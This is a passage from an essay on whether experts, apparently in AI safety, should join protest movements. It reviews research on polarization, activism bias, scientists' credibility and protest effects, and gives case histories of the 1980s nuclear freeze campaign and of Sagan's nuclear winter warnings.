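Moving towards the centre also doesn't show that a group reasoned well, because the centre can be wrong. Better evidence would show that good arguments persuaded people. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in transcripts from 116 online groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how well speakers justified their positions and whether they said anything new. Groups moved further towards the side their members spoke for when the speakers gave better justifications. New information made no comparable difference. These results are somewhat encouraging, but the ratings counted examples and anecdotes as justification, and a moving anecdote can persuade people without being cogent. The groups with better justifications may also have differed in other ways.

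A deliberative poll changes several things at once, including who is in the room, what they have read and how they talk. *Samtal om svenskan*, a Finnish study by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, kept the groups like-minded and varied how they talked. Discussion rules and a moderator counteracted polarization. So a movement does not have to recruit its opponents to avoid becoming more extreme, although organizers who hold a meeting to turn people out for a protest have little reason to appoint someone to argue the other side.

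This evidence applies to the public claim and the demand, since members influence both. It may also apply to experts, who go to conferences with people like themselves. But an insular field can polarize without a public campaign, and several AI safety experts already thought theirs was too insular. Contact with a broad public might help if it brought in people who disagreed.

### Experts who take a side

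*In Defense of the Ivory Tower* (2015), by the political philosopher Bas van der Vossen, argues that political philosophers should stay out of activism. He reasons that anyone who takes on a job has a duty, other things being equal, to avoid whatever predictably makes them worse at it. A political philosopher's job is to find out the truth about politics. He argues that activism predictably makes people worse at this, because those who identify with a side go easy on arguments that favour it and look hard for flaws in the rest. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a climate scientist or an AI researcher whose conclusions matter to a campaign.

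People with strong views are more likely to become activists, so activists would look biased even if campaigning had no effect on them. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) separates this selection effect from the effect of arguing for a side by studying international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign the side each team must argue. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. The effect persisted after they spent an hour hearing the opposing case, and also when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher.

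This is the closest thing to a clean test of the commitment mechanism, and it gives reason to doubt that clever people are immune. But the debaters had little time to prepare and could check their beliefs only against one another. A scientist may campaign for years, which could make the effect larger, but also has data, referees and rivals who look for mistakes. A direct test would track researchers' published estimates before and after they joined a campaign, and compare them with those of colleagues who didn't join.

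In *Political Activism and Research Ethics* (2020), Ben Jones accepted that bias is a real problem but rejected van der Vossen's proposal of a general duty to avoid activism. He said such a duty asks a great deal of scholars as citizens and could narrow the range of views in a discipline by driving out people who won't give up politics. He also argued that some kinds of activism carry far less risk than others. His strongest objection is that universities have their own sources of bias, since scholars can grow attached to a theory, a funder or a school of thought without engaging in activism.

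That objection has some force in AI safety. A researcher who avoids every protest may still hold shares in an AI company, or have built a reputation on a particular forecast. If public commitment distorts judgement, so does having written a famous paper that predicts or dismisses disaster. Van der Vossen's argument is a reason to be careful about all these sources of bias, and avoiding campaigns removes only one of them.

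### Mistakes that insiders miss

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that campaigning can improve reasoning. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), she asks how Britain came to see that slavery was wrong. Learned people had long argued about slavery without settling the matter, and she doubts that more argument among them would have settled it. In her view, power biases moral judgement because powerful people can ignore the complaints of those they harm and then mistake the silence for agreement.

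On her account, people changed their minds because of contention, meaning public challenges that range from petitions and boycotts to revolt. These challenges made slavery's defenders answer people they had never had to answer before. Enslaved people who resisted also showed by their conduct that they did not accept their condition. The improvement came from who took part and did not depend on campaigners reasoning better than philosophers.

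This is a philosopher's interpretation of history, with no control group, and it concerns a movement that everyone now agrees was right. Contention forces powerful people to respond, but this mechanism can work just as well for a crowd that is badly wrong.

Anderson's argument has a more specific limit in technical fields. The people who challenged slavery included those who had lived under it, and they knew things that members of Parliament did not. Patients, workers and people who live beside an industrial site can have the same kind of advantage over experts. Nobody has first-hand experience of human extinction, so her argument gives more reason to expect useful corrections about whose interests a field has overlooked, or which harms it has failed to count, than about the probability of an event that has never happened. If she is right, the gain would show up in what campaigners demand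 and which questions experts choose to study. The problems that she and van der Vossen attribute to groups of thinkers could both affect a field at the same time.

### When scientists advocate

Experts might lose public trust by campaigning, even if their work stays sound. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed each of 1,235 American adults one of several Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a report of a recent finding to a call for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was about the same when he urged limits on emissions from coal plants as when he reported the finding. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. No version of the post reduced trust in climate scientists as a group.

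So which policy was advocated mattered more than whether one was advocated at all, at least for a single post by a stranger. The experiment could not test what happens when a whole field is associated with a movement for ten years. Its subjects were also members of the public, while Leicht fears that officials will stop listening.

Open partisanship seems to damage trust more. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, later told some of 4,260 Americans about it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them wanted to read its articles on vaccines when offered them. Their trust in scientists generally also fell. Biden supporters' views hardly changed. The endorsement did little to change what people thought of either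 candidate.

These experiments measured what audiences think of experts. If half the country stops believing an accurate finding, it is still accurate but much less useful to a field that depends on persuading people. For AI safety, the two results together support PauseAI's rule against party politics more than they support staying silent about policy.

### Radical tactics and moderate groups

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on how people react to extreme protest. Participants read about movements that either protested peacefully or used tactics like blocking highways and damaging property. The more extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in every experiment. In five, they also reduced support for its cause, largely regardless of participants' prior views. People found the tactics immoral and stopped identifying with those who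 used them.

Two of the same researchers then found what looks like the opposite. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described a moderate group to 2,772 people and varied whether a radical group worked alongside it. People liked the moderates more when the radicals were present. The moderates behaved the same way in every version, but seemed more reasonable next to the radicals.

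The findings are compatible, because extreme protest can make people dislike the protesters and like more moderate groups by comparison. This contrast came from radical tactics rather than a radical agenda. If the result carries over to AI, a group that demands a permanent halt but protests politely probably won't make a group asking for transparency rules look more sensible. The participants also read about two clearly separate groups, whereas Leicht doubts that the public will distinguish between AI safety groups at all. Because the experiment made that distinction for participants, it cannot show that he is wrong.

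A real protest provides better evidence on this. In November 2022, the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and milder environmental group.

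That is a link between two changes in the same person, and something else, such as following the news more closely that month, could have caused both. Social Change Lab, whose staff helped write the paper, is also sympathetic to protest. Friends of the Earth had the further advantage of being famous for about fifty years, so people already knew it well enough to tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Few AI safety organisations are that well known.

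The flank experiments measure whether a moderate group gains supporters, not how well argued public claims are or how good the research is. They matter here because experts have a reason to avoid protesters if the association loses them an audience, and to tolerate protesters if it gains them one.

### What rain reveals about protest

A movement can draw large crowds where voters already agree with it, so comparing votes after large and small rallies would exaggerate the rallies' effect. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using differences in rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Fewer people turned out where it rained.

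The researchers compared rainy and dry counties that had the same usual chance of rain on that date. Local politics cannot cause rain, so the two groups should have been alike on average except for the weather and its effects. If they later voted differently, the likely reason is the size of the rally. Dry counties later had stronger local Tea Party organisations and gave more votes to Republicans in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies voted more conservatively. Each additional protester was associated with well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend.

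This is some of the best evidence that a crowd can influence policy. It also complicates Leicht's view of a crowd as a sign of what other voters already believe, because Madestam and colleagues concluded that the rallies changed people's beliefs rather than simply revealing them.

The method fails if rain affects votes by some route other than the rallies. *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, by Jonathan Mellon, lists nearly 200 variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which might also affect votes. A wet day in April seems unlikely to change an election nineteen months later except through the rallies, so the problem is less severe here than in a study of rain on polling day. But rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer than hundreds of independent comparisons.

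*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Among similar counties, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in those near nonviolent protests than in those far from them. This comparison depends on how well the counties were matched. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used rainfall in the days after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, when many of them broke out, because rain kept people indoors. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans that November, probably enough to decide a close election.

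He also traced what newspapers, politicians and the public talked about. Nonviolent protest turned attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters used violence, attention turned to crime and disorder. The attacks on nonviolent marchers were fairly clear-cut cases of injustice and still became famous, which counts against Alexander's argument that only doubtful cases do.

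Both rain studies concern leverage, and neither measured whether the Tea Party's or the civil rights movement's claims were accurate. Wasow's study is also relevant to the demand, because the people who rioted in 1968 had grievances about race and poverty, but their protests helped elect Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order.

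## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, and both were making their missiles more accurate. Many of those missiles sat in underground silos that only a very close hit could destroy. Weapons accurate enough to do that were called counterforce weapons, because they were aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of large missiles that each carried several such warheads, and the United States was planning its own, including the MX. A government that expects to lose its missiles in their silos has a reason to launch them at the first warning of an attack, even though the warning might be false. The latest arms treaty, SALT II, capped both arsenals but allowed most of the new weapons. The Senate never voted on it, because President Carter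 shelved it in January 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### Forsberg's proposal

In 1968 Randall Forsberg took a temporary job as a typist at a new peace research institute in Stockholm and was astonished by what she was typing. She went on to study military policy and arms control at MIT. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she described her plan to learn as much as the government's experts knew and teach it to the public. She was therefore already a specialist when she wrote the movement's founding document.

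That document was the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which she published in April 1980 with three religious peace groups. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. She gave more detail in *Scientific American* in 1982, and the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* (1985) explained how her version would work. Both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. They could repair old missiles or replace them with identical ones, and they could build new submarines to carry existing types of missile. Cuts to the arsenals would come in a later agreement.

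In December 1979 Forsberg told a convention of 600 activists why they needed a single demand. Peace groups were then demanding everything from cancelling one weapon to complete disarmament, and she thought the mixture confused people. In her view, small demands inspired nobody, utopian ones seemed hopeless, and most Americans disliked the idea of a freeze by their country alone. She also thought that talk of nuclear war by itself left people in despair, so a campaign had to offer a first step. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she told *Time* (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*, 1982).

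According to the historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010), Randall Forsberg at first wanted to pair the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped the second demand before the convention. She also persuaded peace groups that favoured a halt by the United States alone to make it depend on the Soviets halting too. Radicals disliked the result. Fifth Estate's *War without end* objected that a freeze would leave the whole idea of deterrence intact. But the changes probably made the proposal easier to defend, since supporters no longer needed a theory of American foreign policy or had to explain what the Soviets would do in the meantime.

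### What the specialists objected to

*Physics Today* printed the case for and against a freeze in January 1983. Feiveson and von Hippel argued for it in *The freeze and the counterforce race*, and the physicist Harold Lewis argued against it in *The freeze—deep or shallow?*

President Reagan objected mainly that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. Feiveson and von Hippel counted 9,378 American strategic warheads and 8,029 Soviet ones, though the Soviet warheads were generally larger. They thought this comparison mattered much less than how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack. The Pentagon had removed estimates of surviving weapons from its published charts, so they made rough estimates from public information.

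They measured the surviving American warheads in equivalent megatons. The area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its yield, roughly as the yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds, so a warhead of one-eighth of a megaton counts as a quarter of an equivalent megaton. They assumed that both sides were on alert in a crisis and that a Soviet strike destroyed 80 per cent of the silos it attacked, which would still leave the United States with about 2,000 equivalent megatons. The Pentagon had once estimated that 200 equivalent megatons would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry.

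Calculations of how many megatons would survive a Soviet strike are a good answer to anyone who feared that a freeze would invite an attack. But some officials, including General Lew Allen, had a different fear. Allen told a Senate committee that the vulnerability of American missiles might not tempt the Soviets to strike first, but would make them bolder around the world. Such calculations can't refute his claim, because it is about how Soviet leaders would feel.

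Even supporters of arms control treaties disagreed about whether a freeze could be verified. Satellites could observe silos and test flights, and negotiators had already worked out how to monitor both for SALT II. Production inside factories was harder to monitor, especially for small cruise missiles and for aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. The Reagan administration said that a ban on production could not be verified. Several analysts who had defended SALT thought it might be possible in theory, but only after years of negotiation and with inspections too intrusive for either government to accept.

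Supporters replied that a total ban is easier to police than a limit, because any new missile leaving a factory would be a violation. They added that a few dozen secret weapons would matter very little compared with arsenals of 20,000 or more. Feiveson and von Hippel conceded that a ban on building cruise missiles would be hard to check.

The last objection was that a freeze would block improvements. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) pointed out that a freeze would stop the replacement of large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones. Smaller warheads would kill fewer people near a target, but Feiveson and von Hippel feared the greater accuracy.

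A better version of this objection concerns the number of warheads on each missile. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it uses more warheads than it destroys when the missile inside carries one, but destroys five times as many as it uses when the missile carries ten. Replacing multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones would therefore have made a first strike less attractive, and a freeze would have forbidden the Midgetman, the single-warhead missile that the United States was considering. Feiveson and von Hippel's best reply was that the government mostly planned to do the opposite. Its plans included at least 1,000 warheads on 100 MX missiles, and more than 10,000 new warheads of all kinds that could each destroy a silo. A freeze looks considerably better compared with those plans than with an ideal programme of single-warhead missiles.

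### Weak or only simple?

Forsberg's demand was simple, but there was a serious technical case for most of it: halting nuclear tests, missile flight tests and new deployments. A good deal of work already existed on how to verify each of these. The ban on production had less technical support. The weakest part was the suggestion that all this could happen soon, since the much narrower SALT II treaty had taken most of the 1970s to negotiate.

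The campaign's wording also kept more of the specialists' conditions than the banner about the dam did. The words "mutual" and "verifiable" were in the early documents and remained in the resolutions in Congress, and in April 1982 an AP/NBC poll found 74 per cent support for a bilateral, verifiable freeze. But the hardest question was whether a freeze could be verified, and someone could sincerely support a verifiable freeze without having any idea of the answer. Polls also found that most people did not want to freeze a Soviet advantage, so their support depended on the campaign's claim of "overall parity", as *The Texas Observer* quoted it in 1982. That claim was a defensible but disputed reading of the numbers, and very few voters could check it.

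Lewis called the freeze "simple, appealing, and wrong", then softened the last word. He thought weapons were a symptom of conflict between nations and that their spread to other countries was the greater danger. Yet he agreed that a halt to nuclear testing would be stabilising. He was glad the movement would push American negotiators to try harder, but he objected to crowds choosing the terms of a treaty.

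His essay was not obviously more careful than the movement he criticised. He attributed much of the support for a freeze to "anti-technology sentiment" and cited a psychiatrist's view that opposition to nuclear power resembled a phobia. He also called the underground tests that were still permitted "low-yield", although the limit the superpowers had agreed in 1974 was 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

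### Arguments among the activists

The sociologist Robert Benford studied these arguments among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and published the results in 1993 as *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*. Activists argued about what was causing the arms race, what to do about it, and how to present the issue so that people would respond. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter that draws on his research, describes a dispute over causes in which some of the Austin groups wanted to talk about underlying forces, such as the power of the weapons industry, and others wanted to talk about the politicians and policies of the day. An account of the weapons industry might have explained more, but it would have taken a stranger more effort to follow than a complaint about Ronald Reagan.

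In California, the freeze campaign changed its demand to win votes, and the demand probably improved as a result. The organisers of the state's referendum originally wanted to freeze nuclear weapons and spend the savings on "human needs". When polls showed that the measure would fail, they cut the spending proposal, and it passed. Leicht expects a broad movement to take up its recruits' other causes, but here the need for a majority made the organisers drop one. *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* describes something similar across the wider peace movement, whose common ground was "inevitably moderate" because its members disagreed about so much else. Unlike the like-minded groups in Colorado, who talked one another into more extreme views, the freeze campaigners had to persuade people outside their own group.

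Not all activists with stronger views supported the freeze campaign. A veteran of the sit-ins at weapons laboratories recalled in Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* that he and his friends had been wary of a campaign focused more on halting the arms race than on abolishing the weapons. Some freeze campaigners later founded a separate group so they could break the law at the Nevada test site.

### From Central Park to Congress

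On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched and rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Its slogan, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", restored the clause that the Californians had taken out. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze and nine approved it, by Wittner's count, as did most of the cities and counties that held votes. David Cortright, who then led the disarmament group SANE, wrote for the Kroc Institute that 18 million people voted and 60 per cent of them said yes. That majority was smaller than the one in the polls.

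Congress had begun to respond in March, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution. In August the House rejected a version of it by 204 votes to 202. After the November elections, supporters credited the freeze with a net gain of 20 to 30 seats. The claim is hard to accept in full, because unemployment was above 10 per cent and the president's party would have expected losses anyway. On 4 May 1983 the new House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

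By then its opponents had amended it heavily, and both sides claimed victory. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. The resolution also covered air defences. This answered a real criticism of Forsberg's plan, under which Soviet defences could have kept improving while American bombers did not, but it made the agreement harder to verify.

Three weeks later the House voted for the MX missile, with the help of members who had just voted for the freeze. Forsberg said the vote "tore up the freeze movement". The episode fits Leicht's theory of capture very well. The resolution was not binding, so a member could please the movement in early May and still vote to fund a counterforce missile later that month.

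In response, the campaign changed its demand. In December 1983 it decided to press Congress to cut off money for nuclear and missile tests, provided the Soviets stopped theirs. Members of Congress could no longer support both the freeze and the MX, and the campaign lost politicians who had backed the earlier version without giving anything up. The campaign still managed to revise its demand, which Leicht doubts movements can do.

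The Senate had already set aside its own freeze amendment, by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 the Democrats put a freeze in their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Reagan, who never negotiated a freeze. Forsberg blamed party leaders for failing to make the freeze a real issue because they took the advice of traditional arms-control experts, who considered it unworkable.

The movement did better at obstructing particular weapons. In December 1982 Congress held up money for producing the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first such defeat for a modern president. The United States had once planned to deploy 200 MX missiles but eventually deployed 50. Some of that reduction was due to people in Utah and Nevada who did not want the missiles on their land and might not have cared about a freeze.

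### What changed Reagan's policy

Reagan's language on nuclear war had changed by April 1982, about a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress. He said that month that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters that he was with them. Talks on strategic weapons opened in June. Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so his leadership cannot explain the change in Reagan's language or the opening of talks.

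Officials later said the movement had worried them. David Gergen, who ran White House communications, recalled a widespread view that it was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, said he had chaired an interagency group to campaign against it. Reagan claimed "foreign agents" had helped to start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it. Leicht worries that people will dismiss a movement that looks manufactured, but support for a freeze averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983, almost the same as in 1982.

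The movement therefore probably influenced what the administration said and how soon it began talks. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) reaches a similar conclusion about several American decisions to seek arms talks. Wittner goes much further, writing that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, when both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the United States was still putting new Trident II missiles on its submarines, and the Soviet Union's collapse by then is a major alternative explanation for the changes that did occur.

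Other historians emphasise Reagan himself. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the protests. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) places the main change in policy around January 1984 and attributes it largely to Reagan's alarm at how close the superpowers had come to war the previous autumn. Wittner's own evidence fits more than one of these accounts. In late 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. His concern about arms control as an issue sounds like a response to political pressure, but the proposal itself suggests that he already liked the idea of abolition.

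The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 is the best test because its central idea had come from protesters. It eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. Reagan had first proposed the "zero option", giving up the American missiles in exchange for the Soviet ones, in November 1981. On the evening of the proposal, according to History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners".

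By the standard set out earlier, a feature borrowed from protesters is strong evidence of their influence. But the administration borrowed this idea from the banners of European protesters, partly to weaken them. A freeze would also have had a different result, because it would have preserved the Soviet advantage in intermediate-range missiles until the two sides agreed on cuts. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about 600 of these missiles that could reach America's allies, and the United States had none like them. People who credit the military build-up say the Soviets gave up their missiles only because NATO deployed its own over the movement's objections. George Bush, quoted by ZNetwork, made the broader claim that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War.

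The build-up cannot fully explain the treaty, since the Soviets walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in 1983 and agreed to a treaty only under Gorbachev. He later said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, among others, though he was courting Western opinion at the time. The treaty probably required the protesters' idea, the missiles they had tried to stop, and a Soviet leader willing to accept the offer. Harrison likewise estimates that protest influenced Reagan's change of direction more than the treaties that followed.

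### Was missile defence an answer to the movement?

In March 1983, six weeks before the House passed its resolution, Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Forsberg believed he did so because a year of attacks on the freeze campaign had failed to stop it. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as is the involvement of McFarlane, who worked on both the announcement and the effort against the freeze. Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" also addressed the same fear as the movement.

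Reagan had been interested in missile defence since at least 1979, so the freeze movement more plausibly affected when he announced the programme and how he described it than whether he wanted it. If it did affect the announcement, campaigners unintentionally helped to launch an expensive new weapons programme. Reagan's refusal to confine that programme to the laboratory was the main reason that he and Gorbachev failed to agree on far deeper cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986.

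### What happened to the experts

The physicist Hans Bethe opened a talk at MIT in 1969 by saying that most of his audience opposed missile defence and that he was there to tell them why. Residents near the proposed missile sites had started that dispute, and independent scientists had used the attention to explain why the defences would not work. Feiveson and von Hippel, who quoted Bethe's line approvingly, hoped to do the same for the freeze. Starting with the conclusion is a bad way to do research, but Bethe had worked out good reasons for his position before he met the crowd.

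The National Academies reported that some supporters of SALT doubted that a freeze was wise or workable but endorsed it anyway to push Reagan into negotiating. This is the clearest sign of damage in the 1980s, because the endorsements were not candid and would have led voters to think the proposal had more expert support than it did. Opponents of an AI movement fear that their own colleagues will do roughly the same.

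Other specialists opposed the freeze openly and kept their influence, at least with Democratic leaders. Feiveson and von Hippel, who supported the freeze, admitted in print that bombers would gradually become less able to get past air defences under it, which counted against their own side. The National Academies set out both sides' arguments at length. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), suggests that the experts were never fully part of the movement. In his account, many arms-control specialists lent the protest their respectability because Reagan had shut them out of policy, and they needed the movement less once his administration returned to negotiating.

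During the campaign, Congress repeatedly debated nuclear strategy, the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1983) announced a second short course on the arms race, and the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation began funding work on nuclear war on a larger scale. Reagan's early talk of surviving such a war would have alarmed physicists and foundations even without the marches, so the movement accounts for only part of this activity. More money and more courses also do not prove that the research improved. But a physicist who calculated how many missile silos would survive an attack, using numbers the Pentagon had tried to withhold, now had a large audience.

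## Nuclear winter: a scientific claim announced to the public first

*Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article by the astronomer Carl Sagan, warned that a nuclear war could bring months of darkness and frost. It appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with many American Sunday newspapers, nearly eight weeks before the journal *Science* published the research behind it on 23 December. Sagan was a television celebrity and a supporter of the nuclear freeze, but he was also one of the five researchers, so what he told the public can be compared with what he and his colleagues told other scientists.

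### How burning cities could cool the planet

A nuclear explosion above a city starts fires over many square kilometres. Burning buildings, plastics and fuel give off soot, which strongly absorbs sunlight. In light winds the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and carries the soot upward in a strong central column.

The effects depend largely on how high the soot rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is almost no rain in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which can make it rise further. As the soot spreads around the world, it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. The upper air warms, the land cools and less rain falls. Crops then fail even in countries that took no part in the war, and hunger might kill more people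 than the explosions did.

The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention in 1982 to the smoke a nuclear war would produce. According to Physics Today, they estimated how much sunlight it would block if a million square kilometres of forest burned. They did not calculate the cooling. Sagan's group had come to the subject by studying Mars. A spacecraft reached the planet in 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm, and its instruments showed that the dust had warmed the air and cooled the ground. The group tested its method on volcanic eruptions, which cool the Earth by a fraction of a degree, and got roughly the right answers.

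### What the 1983 model assumed

The *Science* paper was *Nuclear winter* (1983), by Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, and was nicknamed TTAPS after their initials. They modelled several dozen possible wars. In the baseline war, the two superpowers set off 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), a fifth of it on cities or industry.

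Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, listed the assumptions about fire in the baseline war. In 12,000 square kilometres of inner city, 10 grams of material would burn on every square centimetre and 1.1 per cent of it would become smoke, producing about 13 million tonnes. In 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, only 1.5 grams would burn per square centimetre, but 3.6 per cent would become smoke, adding about 124 million tonnes. Forest fires brought the total to more than 200 million tonnes. Sagan put the rough threshold for severe effects at 100 million tonnes, so the baseline war would have been close to the threshold if the team had overestimated the smoke by a factor of two.

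The model was one-dimensional. It tracked heat and smoke only up and down a single column of air, so it could not calculate how winds would spread the smoke or bring in warmer air from the oceans. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. The paper's summary called the results "necessarily imprecise".

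### From *Parade* to *Science*

Almost 100 scientists examined the findings for five days at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, before Sagan took them to the public. The *Parade* article came out the day before a two-day public conference in Washington, and the *Foreign Affairs* article followed that winter. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticises the decision to publicise the idea before a journal had published it. It also quotes one of the people promoting the story, who thought the invasion of Grenada had helped because reporters came back from the island with little to write about.

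In *Parade*, Sagan gave the temperature as −25°C, the cold end of the range in *Science*. He conceded that his team might have missed something that would make the effects milder, but thought it more likely that they had missed further harm. In *Foreign Affairs*, he explained that the model was one-dimensional and that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, but he left that correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that could have prolonged the cold. A safety margin makes sense when deciding how much food to store, but it is confusing in an estimate that readers will take as the most likely outcome.

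*Parade* readers also learned that a war of only 100 megatons, fought entirely over cities, could be almost as severe as the baseline war. A note to a table in *Foreign Affairs* shows that this case assumed 3.3 per cent of the burned material in inner cities would become smoke, three times the baseline figure. The smaller war looked so severe partly because of this assumption, which readers could not have learned about from *Parade*.

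Sagan used the threshold to argue for disarmament. He estimated "very roughly" that 500 to 2,000 warheads could trigger the catastrophe, and the superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, so he concluded that they had to cut their arsenals below the threshold as quickly as possible. But the climate effect depends on how much smoke the warheads produce, and that depends on what they hit. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, point out that a country with fewer weapons might give up its other targets first and keep aiming at cities. Even a very large cut might then reduce the smoke only slightly. Sagan did say that the threshold applied only to something like the existing mix of weapons, but it was easier to campaign for a safe number of warheads than for a safe amount of smoke.

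### Critics, and a forecast that failed

Other scientists soon tried models that included winds. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984) supported the basic idea in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*. They found that if thick smoke stayed over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks, temperatures in the interiors of continents could fall well below freezing within days, even in summer.

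Two of the same researchers, Thompson and Schneider, then argued in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) that the cooling would be considerably milder and briefer than TTAPS had predicted. They thought human extinction extremely unlikely and saw no plausible threshold, but they still expected enough cooling to threaten harvests. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, notes that people often treat such criticism as a debunking, although the studies disagreed only about how much cooling would occur. Thompson and Schneider revised their own alarming result while arms control campaigners could still use it, which is a good sign for the field.

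A more basic problem, which better climate models could not solve, was that nobody knew how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (November 1986), by Joyce Penner of Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, compared the published estimates. These varied so widely that a major war might have either minor or massive effects on the climate.

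That same month, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in the *Wall Street Journal*, in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*. He began with Sagan's statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. Holding Sagan to this standard was fair, but Seitz's conclusion was premature, because massive effects were still within the range that Penner had just published.

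Some of the harshest criticism concerned the publicity. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of MIT calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject was notorious for "its lack of scientific integrity". Sagan had thanked Rathjens, among others, for discussing or reviewing a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* article, and made clear that they were not responsible for his conclusions. *Parade* readers, however, learned that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the work, and might easily have assumed that those scientists agreed with it.

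The most damaging episode came in January 1991, when Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the midday sky around the Persian Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and harvests in South Asia did not suffer. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

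Sagan thought the Kuwait oil fires were similar enough to burning cities to justify a public warning, but he was wrong about how high the smoke would rise. Nuclear winter also depends on how high smoke rises, so his mistake is a reason to put less trust in his confidence about nuclear winter. It does not refute the theory, because hundreds of separate oil wells burn differently from a city in a firestorm.

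### What modern models agree on

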